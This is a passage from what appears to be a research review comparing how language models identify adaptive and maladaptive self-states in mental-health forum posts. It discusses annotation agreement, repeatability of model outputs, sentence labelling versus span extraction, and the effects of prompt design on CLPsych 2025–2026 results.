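Gajniyarov (2026), in *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence*, used two language models to label Russian-language comments with 18 cognitive distortions. These are habitual errors of thinking, such as assuming the worst or treating one failure as proof of a pattern, and they overlap with the maladaptive thoughts in the MIND framework. Most of the comments came from YouTube channels about psychology. A clinical psychologist labelled 1,000 of the texts without seeing the models'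 answers, and agreement with the models reached a kappa of 0.73.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.73 means the raters agreed about 87% of the time. The models did well by the standard Gajniyarov uses for comparison, a kappa range of 0.52 to 0.78 for trained experts in other studies.

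However, this figure rests on one psychologist's judgment. It also combines all 18 distortions, so a model could be good at identifying the common ones and poor at the rest. The models found at least one distortion in about 96% of the comments, even though the instructions were meant to make them cautious. They had to support every label with a word-for-word quotation and leave ambiguous remarks unlabelled.

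People who write at length under videos about anxiety or divorce may well express a lot of distorted thinking, but 96% is a very high share. Having so few unlabelled texts also makes it hard to estimate how often the models would flag ordinary comments. Measuring this would require a few hundred comments in which several psychologists agreed that nothing was wrong.

Labels for suicide risk seem much more consistent than the CLPsych labels, though the two sets of agreement scores use different measures. The suicide-risk competition at IEEE BigData used 2,515 posts by 237 members of a Reddit forum for people who are considering suicide. Trained annotators agreed on the level of risk with a kappa of 0.84, and on individual risk and protective factors with a kappa of 0.79.

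The definitions probably help, because the prompt in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which a clinician wrote, sorts posts into four levels by fairly concrete signs. A wish to die without a plan puts a post in the second level, access to a method in the third, and a farewell or an attempt in the fourth. It is easier to tell whether someone mentions having pills than whether a missed lunch frustrates their need for closeness. But people who agree on a post's level agree only about what the post contains, and they can still be wrong about what the writer will do.

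### Does a model repeat its answer?

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt and post can produce different lists of evidence each time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers still need to test whether the answers repeat. Tiny rounding differences in a computer's arithmetic can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely, and a company may update a model without announcing it. Running a downloaded model locally prevents unannounced updates but not rounding differences.

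Average scores on the CLPsych posts look fairly steady across repeated runs. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues ran one of their methods for summarising timelines three times with Gemma 2 9B, and its consistency with the experts' summaries varied only between 0.730 and 0.743. But individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. A system could flag 40 of 100 posts in one run and a different 40 in the next, with the same accuracy both times. That would hardly matter to a researcher counting flags across a whole forum, but it would be a serious problem for a moderator deciding about one person.

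*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) tested how consistently models estimate individuals' scores on a standard questionnaire for anxiety and depression when they score the same speech transcripts repeatedly. The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when each person's scores barely differ between runs and close to 0 when the differences between runs are much larger than those between people.

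Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.95 and 0.96, and Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, scored between 0.89 and 0.93. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on accurate transcripts. On transcripts where speech-recognition software got about one word in ten wrong, the Llama model's scores fell to 0.36 and 0.38, while the other two models' scores hardly changed.

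Transcripts differ from posts, and a misspelled word in a post is usually easier to interpret than a wrongly recognised word in a transcript. The result still matters here because the organisers used a Llama model of the same size as their baseline in both years. Models of similar size can differ greatly in how consistently they give the same answer to the same input, so each one needs testing on the kind of text it will process.

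Averaging several runs makes the result steadier. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) found this for every model it tested, and the arithmetic explains why. If one run has a reliability of r, and the errors of different runs are independent, the average of k runs has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.36, the average of five runs reaches about 0.74. The price is five times as much computing.

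Averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares. If Gemma labels too many elements each time, a vote among Gemma runs will also label too many. Combining different models helps more when they make different mistakes. In the depression results, Samantha-Mistral assigned about four times as many labels as the smallest Qwen model on the same posts. How distressed a person appears can therefore depend heavily on which model a service uses. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) raises the same concern in its title.

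### The models that nobody could enter

The 2025 ban on sending posts to outside servers excluded the strongest commercial models, and the 2026 teams also kept posts off outside servers. Buyanov and colleagues say that using only local models protected the data but limited what they could try. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* reports that its team also avoided outside services.

The restriction is sensible because a leaked post could reveal someone's illness to an employer or relative, but it means the competition scores don't show how accurate the best available models are. The Russian study used a commercial model, OpenAI's o1-mini, for 60% of its texts. However, o1-mini was a small model from 2024, and the study reports a single kappa for o1-mini and a locally run Qwen model combined.

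The evidence that larger open models do much better is mixed. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, alongside 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Qwen. With no examples in the prompt, the larger model was slightly ahead, with a macro F1 of 0.340 against 0.324 for Gemma and 0.309 for Qwen. With three examples for each category, Gemma scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, 0.354 to 0.339. Gulino and Petrucci call model size the main predictor of performance, but in their results only the tiny Qwen model was far behind, and macro F1 rose only from 0.65 at two billion parameters to 0.70 at 27 billion.

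The strongest commercial models differ from these in training as well as size, so they may be considerably better at following a definition and leaving out irrelevant text. Researchers could test this without compromising anyone's privacy, for example by using posts whose writers had consented or by running a commercial model inside a secure research facility. Even a much better model would probably score well below 1 on the 2025 task, because the experts who wrote the answer key often disagreed about which passages to choose.

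## Is it better to label each sentence or to ask for the passages?

The systems compared so far differ in both the model and the task it is given. Some split a post into sentences and ask the model to label each one (sentence classification). Others ask the model to choose the passages that count as evidence (span identification). A few label every token. Two teams compared sentence classification with span identification directly on the CLPsych posts and got opposite results.

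### One post, four designs

The invented post about the new job has five sentences. The table shows invented labels that a fairly careful system might give them under three of the designs.

| Sentence | Expert spans | Two labels | Two labels and "neither" | Token tags, then a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I started a new job in March." | None | Adaptive | Neither | Neither |
| "On Sunday I told my sister how hard it has been, and we both cried." | Two adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |
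| "Today I skipped the team lunch again because nobody there wants me around." | Two maladaptive | Maladaptive | Maladaptive | Maladaptive |
| "I'm useless at small talk, though I do want to get better at it." | One of each | Maladaptive | Maladaptive | Adaptive |
| "Has anyone found a way to get through the first five minutes?" | None | Adaptive | Neither | Neither |

A model with only two labels must call the sentence about the new job adaptive or maladaptive, although it is evidence of neither. In this example, the model labels 34 words as adaptive, compared with 20 in the experts' spans, so it would lose about 40% of its adaptive score on weighted recall, which penalises surplus text. More seriously, such a system can never leave a post unmarked. If someone asks a forum which bus goes to the station, the system marks every sentence as evidence of a self-state. The experts found no evidence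 in 42% of the training posts, and a two-label system would have marked all the text in them.

A "neither" label solves that problem but doesn't help with the fourth sentence, which contains evidence of both states. Whichever label the model picks, half of that evidence ends up in the wrong list. In the table, the misplaced half is the wish to get better at small talk, which a therapist would probably want to hear about. Asking two yes-or-no questions about each sentence, one for each state, would let the sentence appear in both lists. BLUE's separate sentence detectors for the two states could in principle do this.

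Token tagging can correctly split the sentence into five maladaptive words and eight adaptive ones. But neighbouring tags need not match, so a model might tag "skipped the" and "lunch again" but miss "team" between them. B and Patil (2025), in *Transformer-Based Analysis of Adaptive and Maladaptive Self-States in Longitudinal Social Media Data*, considered tagging with BERT but rejected it because they expected broken spans like this.

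Chakraborty and colleagues did use token tags, and removed the fragments by giving each sentence the most frequent label among its tokens. This brings back the problem of mixed sentences. Even if every tag were correct, the fourth sentence would be labelled adaptive by eight words to five, and the self-criticism would be lost. Similarly, a twenty-word sentence about the weather that contains three words of self-hatred would be labelled "neither". The team lists separating the two kinds of evidence within a sentence as future work.

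In span identification, the model gets the post and returns lists of quotations. It might return these for the invented post:

- Adaptive: "I told my sister how hard it has been"; "I want to get better at it"
- Maladaptive: "we both cried"; "I skipped the team lunch again because nobody there wants me around"; "I'm useless at small talk"

This answer leaves out the new job and splits the fourth sentence correctly, which a label for the whole sentence could not do. But it puts the crying in the wrong list. It also merges the two maladaptive spans in the third sentence, which matters little since the only extra word is "because". Finally, it misquotes the post as "I want to get better at it", when the writer put "I do want".

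The missing "do" would barely lower the score in the competition, because BERTScore compares meanings. But a tool that highlights passages for a therapist has to find the quotation in the post, and an exact search for this one would fail.

When a model extracts passages, starting or ending one in the wrong place can distort a post more than misquoting it. If someone writes, "I never said I was coping," and the model returns only "I was coping," the quotation is word for word but reverses the meaning. Classifying whole sentences avoids this particular mistake because "never" stays in the sentence.

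### How language models point at text

Models such as RoBERTa produce an output for every token they receive, so each label can be matched to a word. Chat models such as Llama and Gemma write new text instead, and have no built-in way to point to a word in the prompt. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the workarounds into three groups. The model can copy the whole text with tags around each passage of evidence, give each passage's start and end positions, or quote the passage so that a program can search for it. The organisers of CLPsych 2025 asked for quotations in their baseline prompt, as did BLUE.

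All three workarounds have typical failures. Models tend to correct typos and capitalization when they copy text. They count badly, so the positions they give are often wrong. A quotation can also be ambiguous. If "I can't" occurs four times in a post, quoting it does not show which occurrence the model meant.

Semin and colleagues tested the workarounds on four tasks and measured character overlap with the correct spans using F1 scores out of 100. At finding names of people, places and organisations, Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.8 when it copied the text with tags, 81.7 when it quoted the names, and 27.7 when it gave their character positions. Writing the position numbers into the text raised the last score to 70.0.

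Quoting did much worse than tagging on texts with grammatical mistakes. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 31.3 with tags and 15.5 with quotations. Reddit posts, with their typos and missing capitals, are probably closer to those texts than to edited prose.

The researchers also made misquotation impossible by restricting the model's output. Once the model starts a quotation, it can only continue with the next piece of the original text or close the quotation marks. With this restriction, the Mistral model's score on the grammar task rose from 15.5 to 23.0. The method requires control over how the model chooses each token, which the CLPsych teams had because they ran models on their own machines.

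But a model also has to decide what to mark, which seems to be the harder part. When the task was to find translation errors and judge how serious they were, all four models scored between 10.1 and 14.2 with tagging. Identifying self-states also takes judgement, so a system that quoted perfectly would probably still not come close to matching the experts' spans.

Misquotation is common in some models. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, gave models 186 factual claims, each with a Czech or Slovak text, and asked for the shortest passages that supported the claim. Mixtral 8x7B, the model that B and Patil used for CLPsych, gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the claims. The error rate might be lower in English. Larger models were not always more accurate. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters made the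 fewest errors, but Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as a DeepSeek model with 685 billion. The human annotators highlighted passages on a screen, so they could not misquote.

Models also mark too many passages and put genuine ones in the wrong category. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked 216 spans that models had marked as factual errors in generated reports or as propaganda techniques in news articles. They judged 49.5% of these annotations fully correct. They also checked 108 annotations by paid human workers on the factual-error task, and only about 45% were correct.

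The correct model annotations shared 24% of their characters with human annotations of the same category. A model can therefore mark a passage correctly and still score badly because the human annotator chose different text. The same may be happening on the CLPsych posts, where the two annotators often chose different spans.

Newer systems for detecting depression add checks on the passages that the model quotes. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) ask Gemma 3 27B for the shortest first-person passage that expresses one of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. A program discards any passage that it cannot find in the post, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks. It also discards passages for which the model's stated confidence is below 0.70.

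Some wrong passages still get through. For example, the model once mistook a modest disclaimer in a discussion of tax for a feeling of worthlessness. The model therefore checks the passages again, with their full posts in the prompt, to decide whether the writer is describing their own state. This check could also catch "I was coping", because the full post includes the word "never".

The span step found relevant posts with a precision of 0.17, against 0.10 for the best earlier method, which ranked posts by their similarity to the questionnaire. Recall was slightly lower, at 0.68 against 0.73. On 144 sentences that each expressed several symptoms, precision was 0.68 for spans and 0.56 for the best similarity method. These gains are useful, but they are measured against similarity search, not against a model that labels sentences. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for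 Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) still assigns symptoms to single sentences, using the rest of the post to resolve negation and unclear references.

### Kim's experiment

Kim compared the two designs on five of the 30 training timelines, using Gemma 2 9B in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. The experiment involved prompting only, with no fine-tuning, and had five variants:

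- **Sentence labels:** A program splits the post into sentences. The model gets definitions of the two states and one sentence at a time, and has to answer "adaptive" or "maladaptive".
- **Sentence labels with context:** The prompt also includes the earlier sentences of the post, a description of the MIND framework and two worked examples, one for each state.
- **Sentence labels with context and a filter:** The model first decides whether a sentence refers to any of the six elements in the framework. Only sentences that pass get a label.
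- **Span identification:** The model gets two sentences at a time and returns phrases from them, each with a label.
- **Span identification with an adaptive prompt:** The prompt warns that adaptive evidence can hide inside sentences that seem maladaptive, and urges the model to mark as much of the text as possible.

The table shows recall, with weighted recall in brackets.

| Variant | Overall | Adaptive | Maladaptive |
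|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 0.504 (0.196) | 0.452 (0.204) | 0.556 (0.188) |
| Sentence labels, context | 0.520 (0.201) | 0.488 (0.204) | 0.553 (0.197) |
| Sentence labels, context and filter | 0.499 (0.244) | 0.472 (0.266) | 0.527 (0.221) |
| Span identification | 0.450 (0.220) | 0.266 (0.248) | 0.634 (0.193) |
| Span identification, adaptive prompt | 0.487 (0.172) | 0.373 (0.229) | 0.601 (0.114) |

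Plain sentence labeling had higher overall recall than plain span identification (0.504 against 0.450), but only because it found more of the adaptive evidence. Span identification found more of the maladaptive evidence (0.634 against 0.556), so it is the better of the two for someone who only wants to detect distress.

On weighted recall, span identification comes out ahead overall, 0.220 to 0.196, but its lead on maladaptive evidence shrinks to almost nothing, 0.193 to 0.188. Judging by the ratio of recall to weighted recall, span identification marked a little over three times as much maladaptive text as the experts did, and sentence labels about three times as much. The model was no more selective about maladaptive text when the prompt asked for phrases. It marked hardly more adaptive text than the experts did, and missed most of the adaptive evidence they had marked.

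The filter cut 370 sentences to 232. Recall fell by 0.021 and weighted recall rose by 0.043, so most of what the filter removed was probably irrelevant. Kim points out that the model filtered each sentence without seeing the rest of the post. A sentence like "So I rang her back" looks trivial on its own, but it could be the best sign of recovery in a post about avoiding a friend.

The adaptive prompt raised adaptive recall by 0.107 but lowered maladaptive recall by 0.033, and its overall weighted recall was the lowest of the five variants. The phrases in its worked examples together covered all of the text, which made the task close to sentence labelling again. The model marked roughly five times as much maladaptive text as the experts did, so the prompt did not simply make it better at identifying signs of coping.

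The filter's effect also reduces the doubt about how Kim calculated recall. Under the formula Kim describes, removing irrelevant sentences should have raised the score. The score fell, as it should under the organisers' official formula, so the experiments probably used that one.

One of Kim's two reasons for the success of sentence labels is that sentences are about as long as the passages the experts marked. This fits poorly with Kim's own count, in which about 70% of the expert spans were not whole sentences. Even if the true share is somewhat lower, many spans are probably clauses. Sentence labels could then do well simply because a sentence usually contains the whole clause and the extra words hardly lower plain recall.

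The other reason is that choosing between two labels is easier than finding and labelling phrases at once. That is plausible, but the two-label design also has an advantage unrelated to difficulty. Every sentence goes into one of the lists, so the system can put evidence in the wrong list but can't leave it out. When the filter allowed the model to leave sentences out, recall fell for both states.

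Kim also suggests that asking for spans makes the model cautious, so it returns only unambiguous phrases. The amount of marked text supports this for adaptive evidence but not for maladaptive evidence.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Wang, Na and colleagues (2025), in *From Posts to Timelines*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for both designs and tested them on the ten official test timelines. Their sentence classifier labelled each sentence as adaptive, maladaptive or none. For span identification, they trained one model to write out the adaptive evidence in a post and another to write out the maladaptive evidence. Span identification achieved an overall recall of 0.507, compared with 0.341 for sentence classification.

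| | Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B, compressed | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training for the task | None | Fine-tuned on the competition's posts |
| Sentence labels | Adaptive or maladaptive | Adaptive, maladaptive or none |
| Span identification | One prompt for both states, two sentences at a time | A separate model for each state, whole post |
| Posts used for scoring | Five training timelines | Ten test timelines |
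| Recall, sentence labels (adaptive / maladaptive) | 0.452 / 0.556 | 0.249 / 0.433 |
| Recall, span identification (adaptive / maladaptive) | 0.266 / 0.634 | 0.499 / 0.516 |

Wang's team attributes the result to span identification locating the evidence more accurately. Span identification still leads the classifier on weighted recall, 0.456 to 0.314, which supports this explanation. It also found twice as much adaptive evidence as the classifier and marked only slightly more text than the experts did.

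Any of the differences in the table could have contributed, but the "none" label is an obvious candidate, because a classifier that can skip sentences can miss evidence. If the other training timelines resemble the five in Kim's sample, the full training set has about 2,200 sentences. The experts marked 925 spans, so even if no two spans shared a sentence, only about 42% of the sentences would contain evidence. A classifier trained on these posts would therefore learn that "none" is usually correct.

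The scores fit this explanation. The classifier's adaptive recall and weighted adaptive recall are both 0.249, so it apparently received no penalty for marking too much adaptive text. Kim's filter also let the model skip sentences, but the filter kept 63% of them, more than necessary, which may be why it reduced recall so little.

Sentences with evidence of both states are a further problem for a trained classifier. Someone has to turn the experts' spans into one label per sentence before training, and no single label is correct for these sentences. Wang and colleagues note that classification may not suit posts in which both states occur close together. Their separate models avoid this problem because each one identifies only one state and can use any part of the sentence.

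That separation might also explain the large difference in adaptive recall between the two span systems, 0.499 for Wang's team and 0.266 for Kim. When one prompt asks for both states, the model may miss a small sign of coping near a description of despair. But Wang's team also trained its models on hundreds of expert examples of adaptive evidence. The organisers' BART baseline, which did better on adaptive than on maladaptive evidence, was also fine-tuned and used a separate model for each state. These results therefore don't show whether training or separating the states matters more.

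Span identification gave more accurate evidence than the sentence classifier, but this improved only the summaries of single posts, not the well-being ratings. Wang's team had a model predict the ratings from the post and the extracted evidence. Its predictions were slightly better with the classifier's evidence (mean squared error 2.01) than with the spans (2.17). Because the model had the whole post, it could make up for missing passages. For summaries of single posts, consistency with the experts' summaries was 0.880 with the spans and 0.829 with the classifier's evidence.

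### Results on the official test posts

The competition's results make it possible to compare more systems on the same ten users. The table gives recall, with weighted recall in brackets.

| System | Design | Overall | Adaptive | Maladaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Sentence labels with filter, prompted Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 (0.32) | 0.45 (0.31) | 0.71 (0.34) |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentence labels, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 (0.31) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.43 (0.38) |
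| Sandu and colleagues (BLUE) | Span identification, prompted Gemma 2 9B | 0.56 (0.39) | 0.47 (0.40) | 0.64 (0.38) |
| B and Patil (ResBin) | Span identification, prompted Mixtral 8x7B | 0.47 (0.30) | 0.26 (0.26) | 0.68 (0.36) |
| Wang and colleagues | Span identification, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.52 (0.45) |

The most informative comparison is between Kim and BLUE, because both prompted Gemma 2 9B. BLUE gave the model the whole post and asked for lists of passages. Kim's system had slightly higher recall than BLUE's (0.579 against 0.555) but lower weighted recall (0.32 against 0.392). The recall difference is too small to mean much, since BLUE's recall was 0.569 when it ran the same model and basic prompt through a different software template.

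On Kim's five training timelines, span identification was better than sentence labeling at finding distress and much worse at finding signs of coping. The test posts did not show this pattern either. There, the sentence system found more of the maladaptive evidence (0.71 against 0.64), and the two systems were nearly level on adaptive evidence. BLUE's prompt differed from Kim's in several ways, so this is not a repeat of the experiment, but it is a good reason not to treat Kim's pattern as a general rule.

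Kim's filtered sentence system also scored very differently on the two sets of users, with a maladaptive recall of 0.527 on the five training timelines and 0.71 on the test set. That difference of 0.18 is larger than the 0.107 gap between the filtered system and span identification in Kim's experiment. Five timelines are too few to rank designs this close together.

B and Patil's results resemble Kim's span identification, with high recall for distress but only 0.26 for adaptive feelings. They gave Mixtral one worked example and had it explain each choice before choosing a passage. Their definition of adaptive feelings may partly explain the low score, because it mentions happiness, hope and pride but not grief or justifiable anger, which the MIND framework also counts as adaptive. A model that followed the definition closely would leave out "we both cried" or list it as maladaptive.

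Prompting a model to identify spans does not always have this weakness. Chan and colleagues' winning system, which prompted a much larger model, also had the best adaptive recall in the competition. Size may not be the only reason, since Tseriotou and colleagues report an adaptive recall of 0.49 for team ISM, which used a Llama model with eight billion parameters and put examples from the training posts in the prompt.

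Large models also performed poorly in a more complicated design. Team BULUSI cut posts into candidate segments and kept those that resembled evidence from the training posts. Three models with 22 to 72 billion parameters then labeled each segment. Overall recall was 0.43, perhaps because the filtering step had discarded evidence before the models could label it.

Asking for passages has a more consistent advantage on weighted recall. The sentence-based systems from Kim, Wang's team, BLUE and Chakraborty's team scored between 0.24 and 0.34. The span systems in the table scored between 0.30 and 0.46, and Chan's reached 0.50. Some of this advantage is automatic because a clause has fewer words than the sentence around it, but it still matters to anyone who has to read the highlighted text.

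Prompting for passages can also fail with a small model. Chakraborty and colleagues tried it with Mistral 7B and a Llama model, but the models often invented evidence. They then switched to the RoBERTa tagger that came second. B and Patil, who had rejected tagging in favour of prompting, came eighth on this task.

### The missing test

The evidence does not show that either design is better at finding maladaptive states. Results on Kim's training timelines favour span identification, but those from the two Gemma systems on the test posts favour sentence labels. Span identification also did better in Wang's experiment, but the classifier there had learned to skip most sentences. The case for spans is stronger when there are enough labelled posts to fine-tune a system, or when people have to read what it marks. A forced choice between two labels is unsuitable for ordinary use, however high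 its recall, because it marks every post.

A fair test would use the same model, posts, definitions, worked examples and amount of prompt text for both designs. The amount of text was not the same in Kim's experiment. The researchers would change one thing at a time: whether the model labels sentences or returns passages, whether it can answer "neither", and whether it looks for both states at once or separately. Running every combination with and without fine-tuning would show whether Wang's result came from the training or from the design.

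Whole sentences and short phrases are hard to compare fairly. One solution is to convert both kinds of output to sentences before scoring. A sentence would count as maladaptive if the system had marked any passage in it as maladaptive, and the same rule would apply to the experts' spans. A sentence with both adaptive and maladaptive evidence would count as both. Precision and recall would then measure whether the system found the right sentences, and a separate score for overlapping characters would measure how accurately it marked where each passage starts and ends.

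Posts without evidence should count as well. Kasner and colleagues use a simple score for texts that one annotator left blank:

score = 1 / (1 + number of spans marked by the other annotator)

A system that correctly marks nothing gets 1, and one that marks three passages gets 0.25.

The test needs no new annotation. Researchers could use all 40 annotated timelines by training on some users, testing on the others and rotating the groups until every user had been in a test group. Repeating the runs would show how much of any difference was due to chance, and reporting results for each user would show whether the ranking depended on a few unusual timelines.

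A tool that shows evidence to a therapist can also combine the two designs. The model could search for each state separately and return exact quotations, and a program could discard any that do not occur in the post. The screen would then show the whole sentence with the quoted words highlighted. If the model quoted only "I was coping" from "I never said I was coping", the therapist would still see the words "I never said".

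## How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

Two teams at CLPsych 2025 each ran one language model with several prompts on the official test posts. Chan and colleagues won the evidence task with one prompt but would have placed about eighth with another. The choice of prompt made hardly any difference to the results of Sandu and colleagues, the BLUE team.

| Model | Prompt | Recall | Weighted recall |
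|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Chan) | Loose layout, no example | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Chan) | Headed sections, one example | 0.637 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Chan) | Headed sections, seven examples | 0.550 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 2 9B (BLUE) | Plain | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gemma 2 9B (BLUE) | Expert role and definitions | 0.538 | 0.389 |
| Gemma 2 9B (BLUE) | Plain, run through other software | 0.569 | 0.393 |

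The score rose from 0.469 to 0.637 after the prompt gained a worked example and its goal, definitions and output rules, previously run together, were put under separate headings. Chan's team had too little time to test these changes one by one, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The model seems to have found more real evidence rather than just marking more text, because weighted recall rose by a similar amount.

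Recall fell by 0.087 when the prompt went from one example to seven. This is a cleaner comparison because the layout stayed much the same. The team suspects that borderline cases introduced by the extra examples caused the drop. That may be right, but each score comes from a single run on ten users.

BLUE's gap of 0.017 is too small to interpret, because changing the software template changed recall by almost as much. The team also set the temperature to 0.7, which adds a fair amount of randomness to every answer.

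### Definitions

BLUE's expert prompt defined adaptive states by resilience, coping, self-awareness and positive patterns, and maladaptive ones by distress, distorted thinking and harmful behaviour. This differs slightly from the MIND framework, which counts grief as adaptive even though it is a form of distress. A model that followed BLUE's wording closely should therefore miss more adaptive evidence, and adaptive recall did fall, from 0.472 to 0.414. Maladaptive recall rose from 0.639 to 0.662, but the change of software had raised it by more than that.

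An accurate definition may not help much either if the model already strongly associates the label with a particular meaning. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this on political texts by swapping definitions between labels. For example, the prompt might pair the label "rally" with the definition of a march. If the model still labelled marches "march", it would be relying on the word's usual meaning instead of the written definition.

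When the labels' definitions were swapped, Mistral 7B kept to the original meanings more often than it followed the new ones. On news reports of protests, it followed the swapped definition for 11% of texts and the original label for 56%. On sentences from party manifestos, with 49 categories to choose from, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the other answers matched neither. Fine-tuning made the models stick more closely to the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, and only one combination became reliably better at following the definitions.

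Swapping definitions is an extreme test, because real definitions seldom contradict their labels outright. Adding the correct definitions to a list of labels raised Mistral's F1 from 0.449 to 0.548 on reports of political violence but did not improve it on protest reports. In mental-health work, however, some MIND definitions do conflict with ordinary usage. "Maladaptive" sounds like a word for anything bad, which could seem to include crying. Researchers could test whether the word itself causes errors by calling the two states "type 1" and "type 2" in the prompt and checking whether the model classifies grief more accurately.

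A shorter prompt can work better than a longer one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, Arcan and Niland (2025) tested five prompt wordings by having Llama 3 8B rate extracts from clinical interviews. The shortest prompt, which asked for a rating from zero to three without giving a definition or an example, was the most effective.

Some of their wordings also changed the question, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice in a table of scores. Two of the longer versions defined zero as "a little anxious", which left no rating for someone who was not anxious at all. In the short version, the model had to rate interest in activities the person used to enjoy, but the study's questionnaire scores the loss of interest, so a high rating meant the opposite of what it means on the questionnaire.

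### Expert roles

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is a psychologist. BLUE added this role and the definitions together, so their effects can't be separated. Outside mental health, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details about the expert were riskier, lowering performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. A prompt that gives the model the role of a psychologist should probably leave out details such as the psychologist's hometown or hobbies.

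Giving the model an expert role mainly changes the style of its written answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. The roles made answers seem more expert and better organised but harder to read, and the overall difference in quality was small. They worked best for advice, including in psychology. Finding evidence in a post is a different task, and a professional tone doesn't help with it and could make a wrong flag more persuasive.

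The framing of a prompt can also affect how stable a model's answers are. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) measured how much models' hospitalisation risk scores shifted when the researchers added irrelevant facts about a patient. A prompt that stressed logical reasoning significantly changed the size of these shifts for Llama and Gemini, but one that stressed clinical judgement made no significant difference for most models. A framing that works well with one model therefore needs to be tested on other models too.

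### Layout and output format

Changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can still change a model's answers. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier tests on 11 classification tasks in which adding extra spaces or polite phrases changed predictions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work in which details such as the names of the answer options or the order of the definitions could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. These are worst cases from other kinds of task, but they are a reason to be wary of results obtained with only one wording.

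BLUE's results were much more surprising for summaries than for evidence. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.2 wrote summaries of single posts that scored 0.910 for consistency with the experts' summaries. With a prompt that asked for a clinical, objective summary in strict JSON (a rigid format that other programs can read), the same model scored 0.328. The competition scored missing summaries as 0, so such a large drop seems more likely to come from missing summaries than from bad ones. The word "strict" may not be the cause, since the plain prompt also showed a JSON template, and another Llama model scored only 0.393 with the plain prompt. Prompt comparisons should count unusable answers separately, as Mishra and colleagues did, so that formatting failures aren't mistaken for failures to understand the post.

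The output instructions mattered for well-being ratings too. After the competition, Chan and colleagues rewrote their rating prompt with more guidance and told the model to reply with a single token. With no examples in either version, the mean squared error fell from 2.83 to 1.69. Adding examples to the new version lowered the error only to 1.67, so the examples helped less than the new instructions did.

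Asking a model for reasons before its answer can make its classifications worse. In *Beyond the Flag*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, sorted 516 posts from a suicide forum into four levels of severity. Macro F1 was 0.562 when the model answered directly and 0.435 when it first wrote a short clinical rationale. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so this is one of the few prompt effects here that are unlikely to be due to chance. On single sentences written by a clinician, however, writing a rationale first raised accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765. The researchers suspect that the model strays from the criteria when it reasons about long, messy posts. If so, asking for a rationale may also worsen results on the CLPsych posts, though nobody has tested that directly.

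### Worked examples

The best evidence on examples comes from Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, because they averaged every result over five runs. They compared three ways of choosing examples for the 2026 task, in which the model names the elements present in each post. The prompt included either short passages under each category's definition, whole annotated posts picked at random, or the annotated posts most similar to the one being labelled. The table gives macro F1 on ten held-out users, and cells with several figures show the scores for one, two and three examples.

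| Examples | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 3 27B | gpt-oss-120b | Vote of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Passages for each category | 0.328 / 0.362 / 0.333 | 0.335 / 0.341 / 0.354 | 0.343 / 0.326 / 0.339 | 0.347 / 0.361 / 0.366 |
| Random whole posts | 0.331 / 0.334 / 0.330 | 0.330 / 0.348 / 0.336 | 0.311 / 0.297 / 0.307 | 0.335 / 0.337 / 0.332 |
| Most similar posts | 0.337 / 0.325 / 0.332 | 0.368 / 0.326 / 0.327 | 0.309 / 0.313 / 0.319 | 0.330 / 0.333 / 0.342 |

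Example passages for each category helped Qwen and Gemma but not gpt-oss, which did worse with whole posts as examples than with no examples. Adding more examples did not reliably help. Gemma improved with each increase in the number of passages per category. When given more of the most similar posts, gpt-oss rose from 0.309 to 0.319 but stayed below its score with no examples. All the other single-model scores fluctuated. Passages for each category probably help because they cover more of the categories. Three random posts may contain no example of justifiable anger, while a list under each definition includes one if the training data have any.

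The model that was weakest without examples, Qwen, gained the most from them. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings* shows the same pattern.

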